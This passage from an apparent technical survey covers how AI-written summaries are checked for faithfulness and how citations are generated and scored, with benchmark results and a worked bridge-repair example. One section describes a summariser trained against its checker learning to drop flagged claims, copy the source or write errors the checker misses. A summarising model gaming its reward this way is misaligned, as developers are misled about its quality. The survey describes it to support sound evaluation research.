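*MiniCheck* uses training data designed to teach a model to combine information from several sentences. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together. For "The repair costs £2.4 million", these might be "The repair costs twice as much as last year's repainting" and "The repainting cost £1.2 million". GPT-4 then writes one document that contains all the sentences and supports the claim, and others that each leave out one sentence and usually don't support it. A model trained on both kinds of document has to learn to put facts together. A second method starts from real documents and removes one sentence at a time to see which facts lose their support.

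This produced 14,000 examples. Trained on these and 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset, a model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy in 2024 at about a 400th of the cost. The model gives the same verdict whether the source contradicts a detail or doesn't mention it. If there are several source documents, it scores a claim against each one separately and takes the best score, so a claim that needs support from two documents can fail.

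Automatic checkers are also weak at longer chains of reasoning. Seo and colleagues found that a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck trailed the best general model most clearly on two datasets that require several steps of reasoning. Training on made-up multi-step examples improved a small model's results on those datasets without hurting its results on others.

### Large models as judges

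A general language model can act as a checker, or "judge", without special training. Its prompt contains the source, the text to check and instructions, and it returns a verdict, sometimes with reasons. The results depend on the instructions and on how much text the judge receives at once. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of checker on four sets of human-labelled summaries. The table gives each checker's average balanced accuracy. For judges that checked whole summaries, it shows the result from the better of two prompts.

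| Checker | Whole summaries | Split into claims |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (355 million parameters) | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck (355 million) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) as judge | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| o3-mini as judge | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 77.4% | 73.0% |

Splitting helped the weak checkers and hurt the strong ones, much as Hu and colleagues found. These checkers date from 2023 to early 2025, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than their exact scores.

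LLM judges cost more than small checkers. In 2024, checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost over ten times as much as writing it, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

### What balanced accuracy hides

To test a checker, researchers run it on claims that people have already labelled and count its mistakes. Plain accuracy is misleading because most claims in a typical summary are supported, so a checker that passes everything looks good. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of claim equal weight:

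Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Its balanced accuracy is (90% + 80%)/2 = 85%, better than any checker in the previous table. A checker that never flagged anything would have 95% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Even with 85% balanced accuracy, only 40 of this checker's 135 flags, or 30%, are real errors, and the rest are false alarms.

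The share of a checker's flags that are correct depends partly on the base rate, the share of all claims that are unsupported. If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the supported claims will flag 135 claims, and 95 of those flags (70%) will be false. If 200 of the claims were unsupported, the same checker would flag 240, and only 80 of those flags (33%) would be false. As summarisers improve, a larger share of any given checker's flags will therefore be false. The flags are still useful in the first case, because someone who reads only the 135 flagged claims finds 40 of the 50 errors, and only 1.2% of the claims that passed are unsupported.

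### Artificial errors are easier to find

To reduce labelling work, researchers sometimes ask a model to write errors deliberately, but results on such errors can be misleading. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained for the task reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, a benchmark of these prompted errors, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two benchmarks of errors that models made unprompted. Deliberate errors seem to contain patterns that a trained model can detect. *Can We Trust the Judges?* also used deliberately introduced errors, so its results deserve some caution.

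One of the two harder benchmarks was Chen and colleagues' own, TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 examples of question answering, not summarisation, each labelled by two to six people, with sources of up to 94,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a plain judging prompt, had the highest F1 score at 0.694, ahead of the specially trained model. Every method did worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. Claude's score fell from 0.71 on the shortest sources to 0.62, and the trained model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Checking a summary against a whole book is even harder.

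### Cases chosen because checkers disagreed

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is widely quoted for finding that the best checkers do little better than chance on summaries by modern models. Its summaries came from ten language models in eight families, and eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked the unsupported parts. The checkers' balanced accuracy ranged from 45% when GPT-3.5 Turbo did the checking to 58% when GPT-4 Turbo did.

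Bao and colleagues first ran five checkers and kept articles where the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When five checkers split three to two, at least two must be wrong, so we would expect those five to score near 50%. These figures therefore don't mean that checkers are nearly useless on ordinary summaries. The selection may not fully explain the low scores, though, because the MiniCheck models weren't used to choose the articles and still scored between 51% and 55%.

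The cases were hard for people too. Annotators could mark a detail as "benign" if the source lacked it but general knowledge supported it, or as "questionable" if the answer depended on who was asked. In the first round, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the clear cases and 0.58 when the benign and questionable cases were included.

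Tamber and colleagues later retested checkers on the clear cases only. The best unaided checker, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 68.8%. They then tried FaithJudge, a method that shows the checker nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors marked by people. This raised o3-mini's score to 84.0%. With FaithJudge, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and passed 176 of 203 clean ones.

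The examples help partly because different models can make the same error. If a person has already marked "rust in all six piers" in one summary of the bridge article, the judge can recognise the error when another summary repeats it. This suits a leaderboard, where many models summarise the same articles, but doesn't help with a new document that nobody has annotated. Even with the examples, o3-mini passed 50 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. A judge of this kind might well accept the 1932 date if it happened to be true.

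### The newest scores

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark introduced with MiniCheck, now combines 11 human-labelled datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries and answers to questions. A checker's score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. As of 15 November 2026, nimble-v4-max had the best published score, 79.5%, and the top five systems were within one point of each other. All five are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

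*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% balanced accuracy for a system that combines two decision models with a general language model. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the system is effectively tied for first place. The paper is useful because it gives the two halves of balanced accuracy separately. The table shows their results on a sample of 2,992 claims, and its last two columns apply these rates to the earlier example, with 50 unsupported claims in 1,000.

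| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Flags per 1,000 claims | Real errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 134 | 34 |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 138 | 33 |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 233 | 40 |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 205 | 39 |

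The first decision model and the general model are less than one point apart in balanced accuracy, but the general model would catch six more errors and raise about 93 more false alarms. Which is better depends on whether missing an error is worse than spending a reviewer's time on false alarms.

The checkers also did worse on news summaries than their averages suggest. In the dataset of multi-sentence summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the first decision model caught only 21 of 57 unsupported items, and the combined system caught 33. Some of the gain came from checking the summaries one sentence at a time, which revealed single wrong details in otherwise accurate text.

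A newer, larger model may not be a much better judge. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, one of the top five decision models. Astra scored 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about five cents. However, Astra let through 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev 23%, a gap too large to put down to chance. A higher reasoning setting raised Astra's score by only 0.3 points, although Astra was instructed not to write out its reasoning.

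Astra's 73.8% is not comparable with the leaderboard's 79.5%. Jev scores 78.7% on the leaderboard, so this small sample was evidently harder or its scores were noisier.

Current models differ in how closely their faithfulness judgments match people's. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) compared judgments from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the researchers' own labels. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the labels best, both on the 540 examples used to refine the prompt and on 108 new ones. The researchers chose Kimi K3 for the full study because Claude was too expensive.

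### When the labels are wrong

Scores may have stalled below 80% partly because some of the human labels are wrong or ambiguous. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They found 344 in which at least one of four language models disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three automated judges found sound. On inspection, 117 of these had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and 68 were clear mistakes by the model. In one ambiguous case, a claim about "United" was supported only if the reader knew that the "Red Devils" in the article were Manchester United.

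Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) from 76.0 to 86.0. MiniCheck's score rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and it dropped from second place to fifth. The correction probably inflates language models' scores somewhat, because nobody would have inspected a wrong label that all four models agreed with. The clean-up affected the news summaries most. Of 94 examples from the CNN and *Daily Mail* dataset, 47 were labelled unsupported before the clean-up and 21 afterwards. Some of the 36 errors that the first decision model "missed" in that dataset may therefore not be errors.

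Labels can also be too lenient. The bridge summary has one bad sentence out of three, which makes the whole summary unfaithful under the usual strict rule, but a tired annotator may pass it because it seems mostly right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested for this leniency by having five open models judge each sentence of summaries that people had labelled as a whole. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they matched the strict rule, whichever of the five models gave the verdicts. On the other two, this held for three of the five models.

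A review of a sample of summaries that people had passed, but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence, found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. A checker that passes a mostly good summary despite one unsupported sentence can therefore agree with human labels more often than a strict checker does, and rank above it.

Labels produced by a language model distort scores in a different way. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced TRIVIA+'s human labels with those of a language model that was right about 75% of the time. A judge whose prompt included a few worked examples scored 0.93 against these labels but only 0.69 against the human ones, because the two models made many of the same mistakes.

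### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also score text more generously if a model from its own family wrote it. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives this concern as a reason the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues uses several judges. If the only judge were also one of the models being tested, its developer would have an unfair advantage.

Model judges don't always favour their own output. When Tamber and colleagues had three models judge a group of models that included themselves, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found fewer errors in o3-mini's output than in its own (29 versus 31). The other two judges both ranked Gemini first. This was one small comparison, and the judges were given human-labelled examples, which may have reduced favouritism.

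Adding judges helps less than expected because their errors overlap. On FaithBench, a majority vote of four models that included o3-mini scored 80.2%, below the 84.0% that o3-mini scored alone. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent. Rejecting every claim that either model flagged would still have let through 24 of the 198 unsupported claims (12%), compared with 14% for Astra alone.

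### Training a summariser against its checker

Developers also train summarisers by rewarding them for text that a checker passes, but the checker then stops being a good measure of the result. Suppose a summariser learns to drop the 135 claims, out of the 1,000, that the checker flags. The checker now passes all of the remaining 865, though ten are unsupported. The summariser has also lost 95 supported claims, a tenth of the supported ones. With further training, it may learn to write more of the unsupported claims that the checker misses, which would make the summaries worse without lowering the checker's perfect score.

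A model can also earn the reward more easily by copying part or all of the article, which, as Tamber and colleagues point out, avoids unsupported details without summarising anything.

Evaluating a summariser with a checker that played no part in its training is a partial safeguard. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a summariser trained to include the same medical concepts as a reference note. Such a model might learn to stuff its notes with medical terms, although the reward penalised unneeded concepts. In a competition, the organisers used a separate language model to check every claim in the summariser's notes against the source. The checker rated only 0.08% of the claims in the larger version's notes as unsupported, the lowest rate of any system it scored. This is good evidence against stuffing, but language models had also written the reference notes,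 so the reward and the check may miss some of the same errors.

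## How can a summary be written so that each detail points to its source?

A citation after each claim lets readers check a summary without searching the source for every claim. If the sentence about rust in the bridge summary ended with "[S3]", a reader could go straight to S3 and see that the engineers found rust in two piers, not six.

A system can choose citations after, during or before writing. To cite afterwards, a program looks for a passage to attach to each sentence of the finished summary. For "Engineers found rust in all six piers of the bridge, built in 1932", the closest passage is S3, so a program that checks only for similarity will attach S3 even though it contradicts the sentence. If the model cites while writing, it predicts the marker "[S3]" as it predicts every other word, so the marker can be wrong in the same way. A system that cites first chooses its passages, writes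 each sentence from the ones chosen for it, and keeps those passages as the citations. No passage mentions 1932, but the model may still add the date when it rewrites S3.

Much of the research on citations is about question answering. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 18% of the methods that draw on documents add citations after the text is written, and most of those are used for question answering. Several results below come from question answering and may not carry over to summaries.

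### Copying words instead of counting characters

A citation has to lead a program to the right passage. The model could report the passage's position. If single spaces separate the sentences of the bridge article, S3 runs from character 80 to 133, counting from zero. But language models read text in chunks called tokens, not in characters, and Guan (2026) warns in *Attributable by Construction* that they miscount positions. A wrong position also looks just like a right one. For example, characters 49 to 79 are a valid range, but they contain the cost of the repair instead of S3.

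If the model copies the passage instead, an ordinary program can search the source for the copied words. A match gives their exact position, and the lack of one means that something is wrong. An invented quotation about 1932, for example, would match nothing. But a match proves only that the words are in the source, not that they support the claim. S3 would still match if it were quoted after a claim about all six piers.

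Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used this idea in GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind. GopherCite wrote a claim, then a document title, then a quotation from that document. After brief training, the largest model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. To prevent the remaining errors, the researchers blocked any word that would make the quotation differ from the document, a technique called constrained decoding. For example, if the only match for "Engineers found rust in" in the document is followed by "two", the model can only write "two" next.

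*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares constrained decoding with two alternatives. All three methods put a document's identifier and a copied snippet after each claim. The simplest method only asks for this format in the prompt. The other alternative lets the model write freely, then replaces any inexact snippet with the most similar passage in the cited document. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on general-knowledge questions.

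| Method | F1 for the right document | F1 for the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.9 | 12.8 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 | 55.1 |
| Replacing inexact snippets | 81.0 | 61.9 |

The ranking didn't hold for a second small model, Gemma 3 12B, on biomedical questions, where it found the right passages more often with the prompt alone (28.8, against about 21 for both other methods). On the general-knowledge questions, around 40% of attempts under the stricter methods failed every retry and ended without an answer. The models also tended to cite documents near the top of the prompt. In the biomedical set, which always supplied five documents, 81.8% of citations went to the first two.

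Inexact matching can hide a serious misquotation. Suppose the model quotes S3 as "Engineers found rust in all of the bridge's six piers", when S3 says "two", not "all". The two versions share nine of their eleven distinct words, a similarity of 0.82, so the misquotation would pass the test used by Yeginbergen and colleagues, who accept anything above 0.7. This does little harm if the program then displays the source's own words, because the reader will see the correct number. Displaying the model's version in quotation marks would be worse.

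### Choosing the passages first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, developed the best-known method of citing first. It has three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages worth including, which are often shorter than a sentence. A program locates each one by string matching and drops any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the summary.
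3. The model writes one sentence at a time from that sentence's group.

In the third step the model looks for the sentence *s*ᵢ₊₁ that maximises

*p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁)

where *C*ᵢ₊₁ is the group of passages for that sentence and *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ are the sentences it has already written. Including the earlier sentences makes the text flow better. In a sample of 113 sentences, about 30% were more cohesive with them than without.

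Slobodkin and colleagues compared a version of this method that merges steps 2 and 3 with a system that cites whole documents. Both used Google's Gemini model of the time to summarise sets of news articles. This version cited an average of 75 tokens per sentence instead of 844, and cut the time people needed to check a text from 47 seconds to 22. But people found that the citations fully supported only 79.9% of its sentences, compared with 89.3% for the other system.

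A whole document supports more than a few words taken from it. The model also had access to the text around the chosen passages as it wrote, and it sometimes used details from that text. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed had partial support, and a reader could often have found the missing details just beyond the cited words, in the same source sentence or the next one.

### CAMS, step by step

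Attribute First cannot record that passages from two articles state the same fact. Guan's system, CAMS (Claim-Anchored Multi-document Summarization), merges such passages. Suppose a second article also puts the cost of the bridge repair at £2.4 million, and a third puts it at £4.2 million. CAMS would process the three articles in five stages.

A language model splits each article into standalone claims, about 21 per article, and copies out the quotation that supports each one. A program then searches the article for each quotation. In a sample of news articles, 88% of the quotations matched the text exactly, and another 9% matched when the program allowed for small differences. The program dropped the remaining 3%, along with their claims.

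**Clustering.** A program groups claims with similar meanings across the articles. Similar claims can disagree, as "30 killed" and "47 killed" do, so two claims merge only if an entailment model finds that each entails the other. This check raised the share of merged pairs that were equivalent from 71% to 90%. A merged cluster keeps the source passages for all its claims, so the figure of £2.4 million would point to two articles. CAMS would also record that £4.2 million conflicts with that figure.

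**Selection.** A small trained model gives each cluster *g* a score *s*(*g*). Clusters tend to score higher if they appear in more documents and if their own passages support them. To avoid repetition, the program subtracts a penalty for similarity to the clusters already in the selection *S*:

score(*g* | *S*) = *s*(*g*) − 0.5 × max sim(*g*, *g*′), over all *g*′ in *S*

It keeps adding the best remaining cluster until all the remaining ones score below 0.6. For example, a cluster with a score of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.8 to one already chosen gets 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, so it is not added.

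In the rewriting step, the language model receives the selected claims, each with a label such as "g3", and must end every sentence with the labels of the claims it used. A program then looks up those labels in a stored table to find the source passages.

To verify a sentence, CAMS uses an entailment model to test whether the cited passages support the sentence as a whole, then whether they support each claim within it. The second test is meant to catch unsupported additions such as "built in 1932". If a sentence fails, CAMS tries to repair it at most twice before deleting it.

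Guan gives a real example from articles about a drug recall. Three of them reported that the recall was Class I, the US drug regulator's most severe category, and CAMS covered all three with one citation. CAMS also captured a disagreement about the contamination, which the company blamed on an outside supplier but the regulator's investigators had traced to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model that summarised the same articles in a single step gave only the company's version. It also advised patients to consult their doctors, which the passage it cited didn't mention.

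### What CAMS guarantees

Every sentence in a CAMS summary can be traced to at least one real passage, however badly the models perform, because the program drops claims whose quotations it can't find and sentences whose labels it can't read. The step from label to passage is a table lookup, so no model can get it wrong. Guan admits that this guarantee is easy to provide, since any system that requires labels and stores the table has it.

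Correct provenance doesn't guarantee that a sentence is faithful to its source. "Engineers found rust in all six piers [g3]" has correct provenance if g3 leads to S3, but S3 contradicts the sentence. Guan lists five ways a sentence can end up with a real citation that doesn't support it. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Example | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The extracted claim misreads its quotation | S3 becomes "rust in all six piers" | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
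| The context added to a claim is wrong | "The bridge" becomes the name of a different bridge | 12% |
| The program finds the wrong occurrence of a quotation | The same phrase describes two bridges, and the citation leads to the other one | 4% |
| Clustering merges claims that differ | "Closes for eight weeks" joins "closes for eight weekends" | 3% |
| The entailment model misjudges support | It passes "all six" | No direct figure |

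For the last type, Guan measured only how well an entailment model detects contradictions between claims. The model found 65% of the contradictions, and 81% of those it reported were real. Adding up the rates in the table doesn't give an error rate for finished summaries, because selection leaves out many of the bad claims and verification catches others.

### How CAMS compares with simpler systems

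Guan tested CAMS on MultiNews, a collection of news stories with several articles each, and compared it with Attribute First and an end-to-end model that wrote the summary and cited passages in a single call. All three systems used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8. Citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support their sentence, as judged by a checker that was not used to write the summaries.

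| | End to end | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Recall of sources for facts stated in several documents | Not reported | 38% | 64% |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Average time to check a claim | 31 s | 14 s | 9 s |
| Cited text per claim | 95 tokens | 34 tokens | 22 tokens |
| Relative cost of a summary | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |

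The people who judged support saw only the cited text, not the rest of the article. The end-to-end model's 68% may therefore understate its rate of faithful claims, because the articles may support some of the other 32% in places it didn't cite. Human-judged support depends heavily on how much text a citation covers. This probably also explains why Attribute First beat its rival here but lost to one in the study by Slobodkin and colleagues, where the rival's citations covered whole documents.

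Most of the time saved comes from citing short passages, which Attribute First also does. The further drop from 14 seconds to 9 may only be because CAMS's citations are even shorter, as Guan acknowledges.

CAMS has its clearest advantage on facts that several documents state. A system could raise its recall on these by citing more sources indiscriminately, so Guan tested a control that added a second document to every citation. The control reached 57% recall, but only 55% of its citations were right, compared with 75% for CAMS. Without clustering, CAMS's recall fell to 31%, below Attribute First's 38%, so the advantage comes from merging equivalent claims.

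CAMS was also much better at reporting disagreements. On 245 news stories with conflicting sources, its summaries gave both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the end-to-end model.

Raising the selection threshold makes a CAMS summary more faithful but reduces its coverage. Guan plotted this trade-off for all three systems, using the AlignScore checker to measure faithfulness. CAMS scored higher than the others at every coverage level they shared. Its lead over Attribute First was about 0.10 at a coverage of 0.68, the highest that either other system reached, and shrank to 0.07 at coverage below 0.5. At its usual setting, though, CAMS covered slightly less than the end-to-end model (0.60 against 0.66).

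A CAMS summary takes about 75 seconds to produce, 65 seconds longer than an end-to-end one. Each claim takes 22 seconds less to check, so a reader who checks at least three claims makes up the extra time. Someone who only skims the summary gets little benefit from waiting about eight times as long.

The results come only from English news, and Claude may have seen these articles in training. With Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, CAMS's citation precision was 79%, still above the end-to-end model's 52%. But the share of quotations that the program could locate fell from 97% to about 90%.

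### Does it matter when the citations are added?

To isolate the effect of order, Guan also ran a version of CAMS that added citations after writing. It used the same claims, clusters, selection and rewriting model, but the model wrote without labels and an entailment model then matched each sentence to a cluster. Citation precision was 79%, against 84% for the normal version, so citing first explains little of CAMS's lead over the end-to-end model. But the version that cited afterwards left 11% of its sentences uncited because it found no good match for them. It also cited fewer passages per claim (1.3 against 1.8), since it tended to match a sentence to a single cluster even when the sentence drew on several.

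If nothing in the source supports a date in the summary, such as 1932, a missing citation can warn the reader. A system that must cite everything has to either delete the date or cite a passage that doesn't support it.

In *TracSum*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that order had a larger effect. They built a benchmark from 500 abstracts of medical studies on melanoma. For each abstract, a system summarises seven aspects, such as the treatment, its duration and its side effects, and cites the relevant sentences. If the abstract doesn't cover an aspect, the right answer is "Unknown". Chu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this in three orders.

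| Order | Claim recall | Claim precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose sentences, then write | 79.8% | 67.2% | 74.8% |
| Write and cite together | 80.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Write, then find sentences | 81.2% | 58.1% | 64.1% |

Claim recall is the share of the reference summary's claims that the system's summary includes, and claim precision is the share of the system's claims that the reference supports. The scores came from an entailment model and correlated only moderately with a human annotator's (about 0.6). The three-point gap in citation F1 between the top two rows is therefore weak evidence of a difference, but the gap of nearly 11 points between the top and bottom rows is stronger evidence.

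The summariser in the top row received the whole abstract as well as the chosen sentences. When it had only the chosen sentences, its claim recall fell to 67.1%, possibly because the abstract explained abbreviations in sentences that weren't chosen. Giving the model the full text recovers those details, but also lets it use sentences that it doesn't cite.

A third comparison favours citing afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested both approaches on question answering, scientific citation and fact-checking. On one set of questions, the most elaborate method of citing afterwards included 75% of the correct citations, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. In fact-checking, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but included only 27% of the correct citations, compared with 74% for citing afterwards.

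These methods also differed in other ways, including how they searched for evidence. Adding a search step often made more difference than when the citing was done. In fact-checking, it raised the accuracy of citing while writing from 27% to 77%. The studies by Guan and by Chu and colleagues are better evidence about order itself, because they changed the order and kept most other things the same. Both favour citing first, by margins ranging from slight to clear, but each tested only one kind of text.

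### Training a model to cite

CAMS needs 7 to 14 language model calls for each summary. Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model, sui-1, to write a summary and its citations together. It has 24 billion parameters and can process documents of up to 100,000 tokens in one pass.

Before the model sees the source, a program can put a tag such as "a3f5e823" on every sentence, so that the model cites a sentence by writing its tag instead of giving its position or quoting it. The program computes the tag from the sentence's text, using eight characters that allow about 4.3 billion combinations. If the model invents a tag at random for a document of 5,000 sentences, the chance that it matches a real one is less than one in 800,000, so a program will almost always catch it. Simple numbering is less safe, because a model that writes "[4]" instead of "[3]" has still cited a real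 sentence. With tags, the model can still copy the wrong one, and identical sentences in different parts of a document share a tag.

A stronger model wrote the training summaries, mostly of German parliamentary documents, web pages and Wikipedia. A program checked whether every tag in a summary existed in its source, and 95.2% of the summaries passed. Further filters removed summaries that were vague or had their citations bunched together, which left 22,152 training examples.

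On 225 test documents, sui-1 passed 84.2% of a language model's checks, while four open models without this training passed between 43% and 56%. A comparison with Mistral Small, the model sui-1 started from, shows that the improvement was not in accuracy.

| Check | Mistral Small | sui-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing that the source doesn't support | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Covers the main points | 12.6% | 60.0% |
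| Follows the required format | 13.7% | 89.5% |

None of the five checks tested whether a cited sentence supports the claim before it. The score therefore shows that sui-1 learned to write fuller summaries in the right format, but not that its citations are correct. Citations are also missing from one of the five bullet points in a sample English summary and from several sentences in a German one. The training instructions may be part of the cause. They prohibited citing several sentences together and allowed each tag to appear only once, so a source sentence that supported two claims could be cited for only one.

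### Citations in deployed tools

Anthropic's Claude models have a built-in citation feature. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, a program first splits each document into sentences. The model marks the sentences it is citing in a standard format, and a program turns these marks into the cited text and its location, so the model never has to count characters. The location is a character range for plain text and a page range for PDFs. Users who want larger or smaller units can divide the document themselves.

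The cited text comes directly from the document, so the model can't misquote it. The programmer Simon Willison likens this to "Deterministic Quoting", a design by Matt Yeung in which a program copies quotations without letting the model alter them. In a May 2026 version of its documentation, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

This guarantee is narrower than the one in CAMS because each citation leads to real text, but a claim may have no citation. Anthropic advises users who want to extract specific facts from a document to check that each fact has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one. Prompting for only structured data may produce few citations or none. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text.

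Citations can also point to transcripts of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Transluce, a research organisation, notes that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so few people will read a whole collection. Its tool Docent reads the transcripts and answers a user's question, such as why one model fails more often than another, in a report. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the report cites every run behind each claim.

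A typical analysis has two stages. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one model reads 100 transcripts separately and writes a sentence or two about the mistakes in each. A second model then sorts these notes into groups without seeing the transcripts. If a note is wrong, the error carries over into its group, and even with a citation to the run, a reader has to open the transcript to find it. Docent makes the transcript easy to open by turning the identifiers in its results tables into links. But a link to a whole run, like a citation to a whole document, still leaves a lot to read.

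Transluce also warns that models are more likely to invent an answer if the transcripts don't contain one. It advises against asking a model to confirm a suspected difference between two transcripts, because the model is likely to report a difference even if there isn't one. It is safer to have the model assess each transcript separately and then compare the results.

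## How are citations scored, and how precise should they be?

A citation may lead to a real passage that doesn't support the sentence. Researchers therefore measure citation recall (whether the cited passages together support the sentence) and citation precision (whether each passage contributes to that support). The usual definitions come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE tests answers to questions, but its measures also work for summaries.

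### Recall and precision

Let *C* be the passages that a sentence *s* cites. Let φ(*C*, *s*) be 1 if an entailment model classifies *s* as entailed by those passages joined together, and 0 otherwise.

- A sentence's recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, *c* doesn't support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it without *c*.
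- A citation's precision is 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The summary's recall (*R*) is the average over its sentences, and its precision (*P*) is the average over its citations. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) defines as their harmonic mean:

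F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the last sentence of the bridge summary, "It will close for eight weeks", cites S4, which gives the closure, and S5, which reports a trader's objection. The two passages together entail the sentence, so its recall is 1. S4 supports the sentence on its own, so S4 scores 1 for precision. S5 doesn't support it, and S4 is enough without S5, so S5 is irrelevant and scores 0. The sentence's precision is the average of these scores, 1/2, and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

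With plausible citations for the other two sentences, the whole summary scores as follows:

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a bridge repair in March, at a cost of £2.4 million | S1, S2 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Engineers found rust in all six piers of the bridge, built in 1932 | S3 | 0 | 0 |
| It will close for eight weeks | S4, S5 | 1 | 1, 0 |
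| Whole summary | | 2/3 | 3/5 |

Its F1 is about 0.63. Neither S1 nor S2 fully supports the top sentence alone, but removing either would leave part of it unsupported, so neither is irrelevant. If two articles gave the cost, a sentence about it could cite both without losing precision. Gao and colleagues allow this because people often cite extra sources for important claims, such as medical advice.

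A system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying a passage and citing it, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Correct answers can also have poor citations. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT answered questions from memory and a program then added citations. ChatGPT gave 38.3% of the expected short answers, nearly as many as when it had passages to read (40.4%), but its citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when it had the passages.

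### Partial support

If the sentence about the council's approval cited only S1, its recall and precision would both be 0 under ALCE's rules. It would get the same scores if it cited only the trader's objection instead, even though S1 confirms the approval and the month.

The irrelevance rule can also penalise a useful citation. Suppose the sentence cites S1 and a second article that gives both the approval and the cost. S1 alone doesn't support the whole sentence, but the second article does, so S1 counts as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

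In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested whether automatic checkers could distinguish full, partial and no support. One example of partial support involved the statement that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page confirmed the humidity but not the location.

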